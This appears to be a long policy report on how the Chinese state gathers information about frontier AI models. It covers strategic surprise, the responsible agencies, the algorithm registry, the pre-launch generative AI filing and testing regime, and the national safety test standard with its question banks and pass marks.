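# How the Chinese government learns about frontier AI: mandatory disclosure, model access and the limits of both

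## What the Chinese state needs to know, and who collects it

The Chinese government learns about advanced artificial intelligence partly by requiring companies to report to it. A developer that offers a generative AI service to the public in China files documents with the internet regulator. Companies report flaws in their software to the industry ministry, and since October 2026 exporters of AI have faced registration and licensing duties. State-linked institutes also test models. Most of these arrangements don't cover foreign companies that keep their best models out of China. This is the background to a 2026 request for access to Mythos, a model from the American developer Anthropic.

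Xi Jinping gave one reason for wanting such information at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, when he called for systems of "technical monitoring, risk early warning, and emergency response", as translated in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. Ambition is another reason. In April 2025 Xi urged the Politburo to seize the advantage in AI, and Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, reads that speech as tacit acceptance that artificial general intelligence is within reach. If the leadership learns about advances in AI late, it could be unprepared for the risks and lose the advantage it seeks.

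### Strategic surprise

Here, a strategic surprise occurs when a government discovers, too late to prepare, that a capability affecting its security already exists. *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026) adds that the surprised party has to be a policymaker, so a surprise can occur even if a junior analyst saw it coming. It also adds that an error in timing alone can be enough for a surprise. For example, American intelligence expected a Soviet atomic bomb, but at least five years later than the test of August 1949.

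In *Beyond the Binary*, Ikani (2025) distinguishes between warnings that fail in the analysis, on their way through the bureaucracy, and with a decision-maker who does not want to hear them. Disclosure rules mostly help with the analysis and do much less about the other two problems.

The standard example of an AI advance that surprised Beijing is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, says China was "stunned" by it. Many in the Communist Party had believed that the country had largely caught up with the United States, because it led in facial recognition and computer vision. More disclosure from Chinese companies would have helped only indirectly, by showing officials how far behind those companies were.

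DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025, surprised people in the other direction. Nvidia's share price then fell by about 17% in one day, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Meyer (2025) wrote in *Fortune* that the Trump administration "appears to have been blindsided". OpenAI had told senior American officials, including members of the National Security Council, that it believed it was four to six months ahead of its competition, according to The Washington Times (2025).

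R1 may have surprised Beijing too. Singer and Sheehan write that China's leaders were "seemingly surprised by their developers' success", which they infer largely from how the leadership behaved afterwards. Some facts count against a complete surprise. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, spoke at a symposium that Premier Li Qiang chaired on the day R1 came out, as the state broadcaster CGTN (2025) reported. The science ministry had designated DeepSeek's predecessor firm a "high-tech enterprise" in 2020 and again in 2023, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Predicting the Next 'DeepSeek Event'*. But ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek's Secret to Success* describes a self-funded company that neither followed a state project nor benefited directly from AI industrial policy, which would make surprise more plausible.

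Somebody in the premier's circle thought DeepSeek was worth inviting before R1 appeared, perhaps because of the V3 model it had released in December. The invitation shows that officials knew about the company, but not that anyone in government had measured the model.

Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is a less clear-cut case. *After Mythos*, by Rosen and Covino, notes that Anthropic judged the preview version's cyber capabilities too dangerous for public release. The Next Web, relaying a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, says Chinese officials fear the model could be used as an offensive weapon. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that nobody should have been surprised, because much weaker models were already finding previously unknown software flaws in 2025. That may be right, but a government cannot infer from a trend what a particular model can do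 to its own networks. Beijing learned of Mythos from Anthropic's announcement and had no obvious way to check the company's claims.

### Models, weights and three depths of insight

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached anywhere at the time. Its weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model. Some developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba (with its Qwen family), have released open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Others keep the weights on their own machines and sell access to the model through an app or an API, which lets other programs send it requests.

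Leading AI companies also have undisclosed models that are more capable than the public ones. The America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, estimates that the best of these were about two months ahead in early 2026. A government that waits for public releases will therefore always learn about new capabilities somewhat late, and the delay depends on what it can see before release.

Written disclosure, in which officials read documents about a system but do not use it, provides the least insight. Officials can learn that a model exists, who built it and for what purpose, where the company says its training data came from, and how it scored on the company's own tests, but they cannot verify any of this from the documents alone. Gaps in testing may be a bigger problem than dishonesty. A company that has tested its model only for politically unacceptable answers can file a complete and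 honest dossier that contains nothing about hacking.

Query access lets officials give the model questions or tasks and see its responses. They can run a content test, which checks whether answers obey political and legal limits on speech, or a capability test, which checks what the model can do, such as finding software flaws or acting without supervision. Success on a task is good evidence that the model has a capability, but failure is weak evidence that it lacks one, since the model may have refused because of its safety training, or the testers may have prompted it badly or not given it the right tools. The company can also see the queries, which an intelligence service may dislike, and it chooses which version of the model answers them.

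An agency that has a model's weights can run it unobserved on its own computers. It can train the model to stop refusing requests, test it for as long as it likes, and use it for its own work. All of this requires chips and skilled engineers. But the weights contain no readable account of the training data or methods, and no information about the model the company is training next.

ChinaTalk's contributors illustrated the difference with invented scenarios about a future Chinese model with Mythos-like abilities. In one, the developer sells the public API access and withholds the full weights. In another, it installs the full model inside government bodies and gives everyone else a weakened version. The scenarios show how much it matters which version of a model an agency gets, and in what form.

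When DeepSeek releases a model with open weights, the Chinese and US governments get access to those weights on the same day. Compulsory disclosure therefore gives the Chinese state an edge mainly in the weeks or months before such a release, and for models that companies never publish.

### The agencies

No single body in Beijing collects all this information. The best public guide to who does what is Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, written after the Trump–Xi summit of May 2026. Sheehan describes it as partly informed speculation. The table below draws mainly on it, but the information on police inspection powers comes from a legal guide, Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026).

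| Body | Role in AI policy | Information within its reach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Writes and enforces most binding AI rules | Filings and security assessments from AI services |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Industrial uses of AI; technical support for regulation | Mandatory reports of software flaws |
| Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) | Export controls on technology | Information from exporters |
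| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planner | Coordinates AI policy across ministries | Plans for computing capacity and data |
| Ministry of Public Security (MPS), the police ministry | Law enforcement | Findings from inspections of internet companies |
| Ministry of State Security (MSS), the main civilian intelligence service | Takes part in testing related to cyber vulnerabilities | Test findings; intelligence from abroad |
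| TC260, a standards committee | Writes technical standards for AI security | Little directly, but its standards shape what companies test |

The CAC matters most, and it is close to the top leadership because it serves as the office of a Party commission on cyberspace chaired by Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff. Its expertise, though, is in censorship. Sheehan reports that over roughly the past two years the CAC and the bodies under it have begun to address AI-enabled cyberattacks and the risks of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. Yet Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) describes Chinese regulators as still focused primarily on content and information security. Both can be right if officials' concerns have grown faster than the regulator's routine work.

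The compliance firm Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) notes that TC260 formally sits under the national standards administration, while Sheehan places it under the CAC. He also warns that formal and actual control often differ in the Chinese bureaucracy.

Little is known about how these bodies pass findings to each other. The NDRC received its coordinating role after ChatGPT's release, but the leadership never announced it, and Sheehan could not confirm how the coordination works. Findings might also go through the science ministry, which advises top leaders on where AI is heading. Another problem, according to one ChinaTalk contributor, is that the people who know enough about the technology to brief the government also have a stake in the AI race. In Ikani's terms, China could do well on analysis and still fail in transmission.

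### Ranks of legal instrument

China has no single AI law. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* explains that regulators have added targeted rules on top of general legislation, and that how binding a requirement is depends on the type of document it appears in.

The National People's Congress or its Standing Committee passes laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law. Ministries and bodies such as the CAC issue departmental measures, which rank below laws but also bind companies. The CAC issued the main measure on generative AI in July 2023, with the NDRC as second signatory and five other agencies also signing. aisafetychina's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that the CAC and four other agencies issued a measure on AI companions in April 2026.

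Standards supply the technical detail. Companies must follow mandatory national standards (coded GB), one of which sets out how to label AI-generated content. Recommended standards (GB/T) are officially voluntary but can be hard to ignore, because a regulator may use them to judge whether a company has met a binding but vague duty.

Frameworks and ethical principles are not binding. The law firm Morrison Foerster puts TC260's May 2026 guidance on AI applications in this category. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework is also non-binding. Its second version, from 2025, gives considerable attention to extreme risks such as loss of human control. The framework does not require companies to test for loss of control, but Sheehan reports that it now serves as a roadmap for batches of new technical standards. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging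 AI Risks* makes a similar point, that the CAC was slow to issue new binding rules after its generative AI rules and kept its influence through TC260.

### Growth, control and the demand for information

The state has pressed companies harder at some times than at others, which Singer and Sheehan explain as a cycle. Chinese leaders loosen the rules and push for growth when they feel technologically vulnerable, then reassert control when they feel strong. From 2017 to early 2020, the government invested heavily in AI and regulated it little. Between 2020 and late 2022, it was confident in its companies and its economy, so it cracked down on the technology sector, and the CAC wrote the first algorithm rules.

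ChatGPT and a weak economy then reversed the direction of policy. In April 2023 the CAC published a draft that would have required developers to guarantee the truth and accuracy of all training data and outputs, which was effectively impossible. Scholars objected in public, Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly, and the final version in July was softer. The current period began with DeepSeek-R1. Confidence has returned but the economy is still weak, and Singer and Sheehan decline to predict which will shape policy more.

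The account is persuasive about tone, but it rests on few policy swings. Technological confidence and economic growth moved together until 2025, so the earlier record cannot show which of them drove policy. Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) described the three agencies' policy document on AI agents as pursuing development and security simultaneously, which doesn't look much like a swing from one to the other.

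Carnegie's history also shows that the state's system for collecting information survived the loosening, which may matter more for what the state knows. The CAC built its algorithm registry during the crackdown, learned from it which information was useful, and adapted it for generative AI while the government was easing off. After R1, officials also exerted control in ways that no AI rule describes. Singer and Sheehan cite reports that Zhejiang officials screened investors before they could meet DeepSeek's leadership, and that some employees surrendered their passports. Officials that close to a company probably hear things that never appear in a filing.

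### What outsiders can check

Chinese authorities publish their rules, but they mostly do not publish companies' filings, test results or security agencies' requests. The rules are therefore much better evidence of what officials may demand than of what they have learned. Carlos Perez, an executive at the security company TrustedSec, told The Cipher Brief that outsiders have limited visibility into the capabilities of China's non-public models. Outsiders also have limited visibility into what the government knows about those models.

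Informal contact makes this worse. Judging from outside, one ChinaTalk contributor believes that developers talk to regulators regularly and would probably seek informal approval before releasing a dangerous model. He also thinks that the government does not seem to monitor releases for cyber or biological capabilities. Outsiders appear to have little evidence to work from. Four contributors who follow the subject closely gave estimates from 10% to 45% for the chance that Beijing would keep a Mythos-level Chinese model inside labs and ministries.

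Much of what is known about how this works in practice comes from journalists citing unnamed sources, as in the Bloomberg report on Mythos. Such reports may well be accurate, but readers cannot check them against a document, so claims below that depend on unnamed sources are labeled as such.

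## The 2022 algorithm registry

China first made companies describe their algorithms to the state in March 2022, when its rules on recommendation algorithms took effect. A recommendation algorithm is software that decides what each user of an app sees, such as the next video in a feed or the order of search results. The CAC, the MIIT, the police ministry and the market regulator issued the rules together. Companies file their descriptions through an online system, usually called the algorithm registry, which the CAC runs.

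The rules were mostly about how apps spread information, but most entries in the registry are now for generative AI. These made up about 87% of the 5,822 entries that 3,787 organisations had filed by November 2025, according to Pi, Li and Singh (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance*.

### Who has to file, and when

Article 24 of the rules covers recommendation services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", as Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022) translate them in *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*. The rules don't define these phrases, so lawyers look to a 2018 regulation, which lists forums, blogs, chat groups, short video and livestreaming, plus any other service that gives the public a channel for its opinions or could move people to act together. In *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*,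 a note from the law firm Han Kun, 解 and 赵 (2023) advise reading the phrases broadly. A service may qualify if it is open to unspecified users or lets users post comments. This reading covers most popular consumer apps, but not a model that a company uses only in-house.

A company must file within ten working days of starting the service, report any changes within ten working days, and cancel the filing within twenty working days of shutting the service down. After a company files, the CAC or its provincial office has 30 working days to respond. If the materials are complete, it must issue a filing number and publish the entry. The written rules therefore only require officials to check that the filing is complete, and the product is already public by then, so the registry provides little early warning.

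In practice, filing is slower and stricter than the written rules suggest. 解 and 赵 say it usually takes two to three months because officials often send materials back for correction. App stores have also made filing closer to a condition of launch. On 31 July 2023 a leading app store operator announced the removal of nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services, telling developers that they lacked the required permits. Pi and colleagues report that some stores now ask for a filing number before they list a new app.

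In January 2023 a second set of rules extended the filing duty to "deep synthesis", the official term for synthetic media such as AI-generated images, video and voices. The 2022 rules had already mentioned generative algorithms, so the bigger change was in who had to file. Besides companies that offer a service to users, the duty now covered those that supply the technology to others, which the rules call technical supporters. These include model developers whose names users may never see. Baidu, for example, has one filing for its consumer chatbot ERNIE and another for the version it sells to businesses, according to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a ChinaTalk article by Bit Wise based partly on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024. Since 2023, public generative AI services have also had to go through a separate, more demanding filing.

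### What companies submit

The CAC published the first 30 entries in August 2022. Most were a single page with six short answers. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, found them "almost completely devoid of meaningful detail". Their example is the "hot search" list on Weibo, a social media platform. According to the entry, the ranking works roughly like this:

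score = (search popularity + discussion popularity + dissemination popularity) × interaction rate coefficient

As they point out, someone could have guessed this without ever seeing the algorithm. Regulators would have learned almost nothing if this were all they had received.

But regulators receive more than the public does. Sheehan and Du read the user manual that companies can download from the registry's website and found screenshots of pages that do not appear in the public entries. On one page, the company names each open-source and self-built training data set, says where the data came from, and states whether the algorithm takes in biometric or other personal information. On another, it uploads a security self-assessment as a PDF. The manual gives only the titles of two further pages, "Algorithm Strategy" and "Algorithm Risk and Prevention Mechanism", so their contents remain unknown.

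Sheehan and Du describe the list of data sets as a requirement, but Pekingnology's *What "algorithm details" Beijing asked for from Chinese tech giants*, a newsletter's reading of the same manual from August 2022, says the whole block on training data was optional. If so, the CAC could have a full list from one company and none from another. *Deciphering the AIGC Compliance Blueprint (Part II)*, a guide from the law firm Zhong Lun, says the self-assessment must also cover the algorithm's data, which may partly make up for any gaps.

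The table below combines these accounts with the field list in Pi and colleagues.

| Part of the filing | What the company provides | What the public sees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company | Business licence, identity of the legal representative and of the person responsible for the algorithm, signed commitment | Company name |
| Security management | Department in charge; policies on monitoring, emergencies and ethics review | Nothing |
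| Basic algorithm information | Name, type, version, launch date, field of application | Name and type |
| Detailed attributes | Short description, data sources, use of biometric or identity data, model architecture and logic, risks | Nothing |
| Security self-assessment | Workflow, data, model, intervention strategies, risk controls, conclusions | Nothing |
| Product and functions | How users reach the algorithm, monthly active users, personalisation controls, protections for minors | Product name |
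| Text for publication | Basic principle, operating mechanism, use and purpose | All of it |

Officials approve the company's own details first, and only then can it file anything about an algorithm.

The CAC has a different self-assessment template for each of seven types of algorithm. All seven cover risk mitigation and users' rights. The template for a food-delivery dispatch system also covers how the system makes decisions, while the one for a generative AI service adds model security, data security and content control. Pi and colleagues write that the emphasis for generative AI is on national security, misinformation and harmful outputs. None of the headings they list amounts to a capability test.

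### What Douyin's public entry reveals

Douyin is ByteDance's Chinese counterpart to the short-video app TikTok. Its public entry, which Pekingnology translated, is longer than Weibo's and describes a process with several steps.

The algorithm collects information about the user's device, location and behaviour, including clicks, follows, searches, shares and purchases. A deep-learning model uses past behaviour to estimate how likely the user is to interact with a given video. The system then applies "sorting, scattering, intervention" and other mechanisms before it shows anything. Scattering keeps similar items from appearing in a row. Each round of recommendations also includes some categories that the user rarely watches, plus a piece of random content, which ByteDance presents as a remedy for the "information cocoon".

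The entry is a fair outline of how a modern recommendation system works, and an engineer at a rival company would have known nearly all of it already. It omits how much a "like" counts compared with watching a video to the end, how large the model is, and how often staff override it.

Douyin's entry doesn't explain "intervention", which may be its most important word. Article 11 of the rules requires companies to set up mechanisms for manual intervention and to present content that fits "mainstream value orientations" in prominent places such as front pages and hot-search lists. The word probably refers at least partly to these requirements. The self-assessment has to describe intervention strategies, so the regulator presumably knows much more than the public about how ByteDance promotes and suppresses content.

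Alibaba's entries are similar. *优酷算法推荐服务公示*, from its video platform Youku, and *高德算法原理说明*, from its map app Amap, describe the two services' recommendation algorithms in nearly the same sentences, although one recommends films and the other restaurants. Youku's entry on its search algorithm is a little more specific. It describes a combination of two standard techniques, word matching and a neural network used to find related meanings.

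刘's *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善* (2025) argues that it is unclear exactly what companies must file and that the system lacks a proper mechanism for making information public. In March 2025, ByteDance opened a website, separate from the registry, that explains the principles of Douyin's algorithm and how it predicts user behaviour, according to TechNode's *ByteDance's Douyin reveals algorithm amid government push to tackle online platform issues* (2025).

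### Did the state get the code?

The registry's first public entries contained only descriptions of algorithms. Bloomberg Law's *Tech Giants Share Details of Prized Algorithms With Beijing* (2022) noted that the list included no code, but that it was unclear how much of their underlying software companies had shown regulators in private. Caixin Global's version, *China Peeks Behind the Curtain at Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent* (2022), added that the CAC "for now requires only basic information". Some people nevertheless took the registry to mean that the government could now inspect the companies' software. Loose language probably contributed to this belief. For example, an analyst quoted in Fortune's *China's Big Tech built some of the world's most powerful algorithms* (2022) spoke of a public list of "every piece of code" that manages people's online decisions.

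Sheehan and Du concluded that the registry did not appear to give the government direct access to the algorithms or their code. Their main evidence is the manual, in which they found data-set lists and PDF uploads but nothing that would give the government code. They add that further reporting supports this conclusion. However, the manual names two pages that it does not show, which weakens the evidence.

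Later descriptions of the filing fit their conclusion. The Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau's guide for companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, lists four main documents, none of which is code: a letter of commitment, a statement on responsibility for algorithm security, the self-assessment and the text for publication. Pi and colleagues list model architecture and algorithm logic among the details that companies file, so the regulator receives a description of the system but not the system itself.

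According to Pekingnology, the self-assessment could be no larger than 20 megabytes. That is enough room for a lot of source code but too little for the weights of any large model. A model with seven billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes, or 700 times the limit.

The routine filing very probably does not give the government code, but an inspection might. Article 28 of the rules requires companies to cooperate with security assessments and inspections and provide "the necessary technical, data, etc., support and assistance". An inspector could try to read that as covering code, or a session at the company's own terminals. Article 29 forbids officials to leak the commercial secrets they learn in this work, which suggests that the drafters expected them to learn some. The filing guides deal only with paperwork, so they cannot show whether anyone has used the power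 this way.

Officials would also learn less from code alone than the headlines implied. A recommendation system's output depends heavily on its learned weights and a constant stream of user data. Without those, an official reading the code could see how the system learns but could not predict what it would recommend.

### How far officials check the filings

In *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers*, Pi and colleagues compared the Chinese registry with Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, under which government bodies publish records of the algorithms they use. They found that the two differ most in verification and enforcement. In China, filing is a legal duty, regulators review what companies submit, and a company that fails to file can lose access to the market, so the paper calls the system "pre-market approval". British departments write their own entries,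 no outside body reviews them, and leaving a tool out carries no formal penalty. In 2022, for example, two English police forces registered a tool for assessing the risk of domestic abuse and promised an impact assessment before deployment. As of 2025 they had not updated the record, although the project had been put on hold.

That label seems too strong for the 2022 registry. Article 24 sets the filing deadline after launch, and Article 25 requires officials to accept a filing once it is complete. The study's own appendix describes the review of ordinary algorithm filings as a "procedural check", with substantive review and testing reserved for the separate large-model filing. Bit Wise found that the original registration was "largely a formality". Registration can still feel like approval to a small developer because of the app stores' demands.

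Pi and colleagues acknowledge that the public documents they mainly relied on do not show how officials verify technical claims or whether they have the capacity to do so. There was reason to doubt the CAC's capacity early on, though the agency has had several years to learn since then. Sheehan and Du cite a report of an early meeting at which ByteDance employees resorted to metaphors and simplified language to explain their work to CAC officials.

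Penalties for misleading the regulator are small. A company that obtains its filing with false materials loses it and, in serious cases, faces a suspension of updates and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. Shenzhen's subsidies of up to 1 million yuan per registered algorithm, ten times the maximum fine, encourage companies to file but do not particularly encourage them to be thorough.

Officials could also check an algorithm without relying on its owner's account. In *如何实现“黑箱”下的算法治理*, 张, 闫 and 张 (2024) recorded what platforms recommended from a user's point of view and showed that differences in the results were measurable. They propose doing this on a large scale to supervise algorithms without opening the "black box".

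DeepSeek first appeared in the registry in the batch published in June 2024, seven months before R1. By November 2025 it had only two entries, against 33 for Tencent. The CAC therefore had the company on file well before R1, but officials could not have learned from the registry's known fields how well its next model could reason.

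## Filing and testing a generative AI service before launch

Since August 2023, companies that offer a chatbot or an image generator to the Chinese public have usually had to complete a filing in addition to the one in the algorithm registry. Lawyers who have guided companies through it say that officials, or contractors working for them, test the product before launch. If so, the CAC routinely gets query access to new Chinese models before the public does, which is more than the older registry gives it. But the known tests mostly assess whether a model's answers are politically and legally acceptable, and several kinds of model never go through them.

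### What the Interim Measures require

The legal basis is the July 2023 *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, provides an unofficial English translation under the same title (2023). Of the measures' 24 articles, Articles 2, 17 and 19 matter most for what the state can learn.

Under Article 2, the Measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. They do not apply to companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. The CAC added this exclusion after consulting on its April draft. 段, 蔡 and 金 (2023) write in *平衡与发展*, another note from Han Kun, that the exclusion greatly reduced the burden on companies that were still developing a model and reassured companies that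 wanted to use AI only for their own staff.

It's less clear whether the rules cover products for business customers. Article 22 counts a company as a provider even if it offers its service only through an API. The American law firm Davis Wright Tremaine suggested in *China's Cyberspace Administration Releases "Interim" Rules Regulating the Use of Generative AI* (2023) that enterprise products, security tools and scientific research might be exempt. A year later, industry insiders told Bit Wise that officials were interpreting the scope broadly, and that it might include some products meant only for companies.

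Article 17 covers services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a phrase the CAC had used in 2022. Their providers must carry out a security assessment under "relevant state provisions" and complete an algorithm filing under the 2022 rules. The stricter April draft would have made every provider apply to the CAC for an assessment before offering any generative AI service to the public (Library of Congress, 2023).

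Article 17 contains little about what happens before launch. The Chinese text requires a provider to "carry out" (开展) an assessment but does not specify that the CAC must approve it. The 2022 rules, which the article cites for the filing procedure, set a deadline of ten working days after a service starts. The article does not entitle officials to a test account. Someone reading only this text could reasonably conclude that a company may launch first and file afterwards. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, describe Article 17 as requiring companies to pass an assessment before deployment. That seems right about the practice, but it goes beyond the article's wording.

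When officials inspect a service, Article 19 requires its provider to explain where the training data came from, what types of data it used, how it labelled them and how its algorithms work. The provider must also give "necessary technical, data, and other supports and assistance". The 2022 rules already required providers to support inspectors, but did not explicitly require them to explain training data. Article 19 doesn't mention code or weights, so it is unclear, as it was under the 2022 rules, whether an inspector could demand them.

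Article 16 lists the departments that supervise generative AI, including those for internet information, planning, industry and public security. It does not name the MSS, although the words "such as" show that the list is not exhaustive. People who take part in assessments and inspections must keep commercial secrets confidential and may not "unlawfully" pass on what they learn. This protects companies against leaks to competitors, but it would not stop one agency from lawfully sharing findings with another.

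Companies must also report some things without waiting for an inspection. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities. It must also report users it finds using the service for illegal activities, which would presumably include writing malware with a chatbot. Article 14 may therefore be the most likely way for evidence of a dangerous capability to reach officials under the Measures, but it applies only after launch and only if the company notices the illegal content or activity.

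### Following one chatbot to launch

A hypothetical company in Hangzhou, the capital of Zhejiang province, has trained its own language model and wants to offer a chatbot based on it. Most of what outsiders know about the steps it would have to take before launch comes from Bit Wise's interviews with Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. The lawyers sometimes contradicted each other and said the procedure kept changing.

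The company would typically start with the ordinary algorithm filing. It would then need a second filing, which lawyers, but not the CAC, call the large-model filing. Bit Wise's sources disagreed on whether the company starts the second filing itself or waits for the CAC to request it.

For the large-model filing, the company tests its own system and writes a self-assessment report. It attaches its user service agreement, its rules for labelling data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. Officials can learn a lot from these attachments about how the company censors its model, but much less about how good the model is.

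The company submits the dossier to Zhejiang's provincial cyberspace office and creates test accounts so that officials can use the chatbot before launch. Some lawyers said that the CAC had outsourced the testing to other institutions, but Bit Wise could not find out which. If the testers are unhappy with the answers, the company fine-tunes the model (trains it further on selected examples) and they test it again, which can take several rounds. Pi and colleagues also describe repeated consultation and testing with local CAC offices, and note that this part of the process has no explicit legal basis.

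The dossier then goes to the central CAC. Some of Bit Wise's sources said the provincial offices run their own tests, while others said the offices only forward documents to Beijing. Practice may differ between provinces. Once the central CAC accepts the filing, it adds the chatbot to its published list, and the company must display the model's name and filing number in the product.

| Step | What happens | What it rests on |
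| --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithm filing | The company describes its algorithm in the online registry | Article 17 and the 2022 rules |
| Self-assessment | The company tests its data, model and safeguards | Article 17 for the duty; a national standard for the method |
| Large-model dossier | The company submits its report and attachments to the provincial office | Mostly lawyers' accounts; CAC notices confirm filing through local offices |
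| Test account | Officials or contractors question the chatbot | Lawyers' accounts |
| Corrections | The company fine-tunes the model and the testers try again | Lawyers' accounts |
| Central decision | The CAC in Beijing accepts the filing | CAC notices for the fact; lawyers' accounts for what comes before |
| Publication | The CAC lists the service and the company displays its number | CAC notices |
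| After launch | The company reports illegal content and cooperates with inspections | Articles 14 and 19 |

The steps from which the state learns the most therefore have the weakest basis in the published rules. Article 19 gives them a little support by imposing confidentiality on people "participating in security assessments", so the drafters apparently expected someone other than the company to take part.

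A test account only lets officials query the model. None of the lawyers who described the process mentions handing over weights or source code. An official could use the account to ask the chatbot to describe the events of 1989 or to find a flaw in a piece of software. Everyone Bit Wise spoke to expected content to be the main concern, but the CAC could also run some basic capability tests if it wanted to.

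Bit Wise heard that the CAC and providers keep communicating after launch, much as the regulator does with social media platforms.

### The tests in the national standard

The best public evidence on what a company must test is a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) is a full English translation. The standard was developed from a technical document that TC260 published in February 2024 and, according to its introduction, supports filing, registration and testing. It is officially only recommended, but Pi and colleagues call it the de facto benchmark for the large-model filing.

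Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped to draft it, so they had a say in the tests they now have to pass. CNCERT (the national computer emergency response centre) and a research institute of the police ministry also helped.

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. A company must write test questions for all of them.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions per risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
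| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, extremism, obscenity, false information | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, disclosure of trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, breach of privacy, harm to health | 20 |
| Failings in sensitive services | 2 | Seriously wrong or useless answers, for example in medicine or finance | 20 |

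These minimums add up to 1,130 questions. The full bank must contain at least 2,000, so the company can choose the subjects of the remaining 870 or so. It must also write at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer. The questions it should answer are meant to stop companies from simply blocking every sensitive subject. Their topics include China's political system, culture, ethnic groups, history and heroes. The company updates all three banks at least monthly, and a separate library of at least 10,000 keywords at least weekly.

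An appendix explains how to run the tests.

| Test | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acceptable answers, judged by people | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Acceptable answers, judged by software | The same 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

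Suppose the Hangzhou company uses the smallest permitted samples. Its reviewers find a problem in 80 of the 1,000 answers they read, and its software flags 95 of the 1,000 it checks. The scores are

(1,000 − 80) / 1,000 = 92% and (1,000 − 95) / 1,000 = 90.5%

so the chatbot passes both tests. It also refuses 288 of the 300 questions that it should refuse, or 96%, which is enough. But it refuses 18 of the 300 questions that it should answer:

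18 / 300 = 6%

The limit is 5%, or 15 questions. Because the appendix requires a pass on every item, the chatbot fails. The company could make the model less cautious, but if the chatbot then refused only 284 of the 300 forbidden questions, it would score 94.7% and fail that test instead.

Luck also affects the results with samples this small. A chatbot that would refuse 6% of legitimate questions in the long run still has a better than one-in-four chance of staying within the limit on a given sample of 300. The published method doesn't prevent a company from drawing another sample after a bad result.

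A bigger weakness is that the company writes its own questions. A score of 92% on easy questions may be less impressive than 80% on hard ones, and an official who sees only the score cannot tell how hard the questions were. The filing includes the question set, so a diligent official could check. Test accounts presumably help with this too, because testers can ask their own questions.

The standard defines model-generated content as the model's direct output, before further processing. This suggests the 90% mark applies to the model itself and not to the finished product, in which a filter may catch bad answers. But someone using an ordinary test account will probably see the filtered version. If so, officials rely on the company's account of how the underlying model behaves.

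Some of the document's numbers are also more binding than others. The 90% requirement is in both the main text and the appendix, but the thresholds for refusals appear only in the appendix, which the drafters labelled "for reference". The main text only requires a model to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to elicit illegal content, and to answer all others. In its introduction to the translation, CSET questions how enforceable the stricter provisions are, given how fiercely Chinese AI companies compete and how quickly they release new models.

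The standard also requires tests of training data. Before a company collects data from a source, it has to check a sample, and it may not use the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". It must then filter everything it collects. An assessor then checks at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96% have to be acceptable. An assessor who carried out these checks properly would learn quite a lot about where a company gets its data. The standard has no comparable requirement to record how much computing power the company used in training or how the model scored on reasoning, mathematics or programming.

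### The questions officials asked in 2024

In July 2024 the *Financial Times*, citing unnamed people familiar with the process, reported that CAC officials were testing the models of ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values*, officials asked each model a series of questions, many of them about politically sensitive topics and Xi Jinping. They also examined each company's safety procedures and training data.

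For one Hangzhou developer, the process took months of trial and error, according to an employee. Companies had to collect thousands of sensitive keywords and questions and update them weekly. The report also gave a limit of 5% on refusals in safety tests, similar to the limit now in the national standard. Lawyers whom Bit Wise interviewed at about the same time described much the same process. The agreement makes both accounts more believable, although their unnamed sources could have overlapped.

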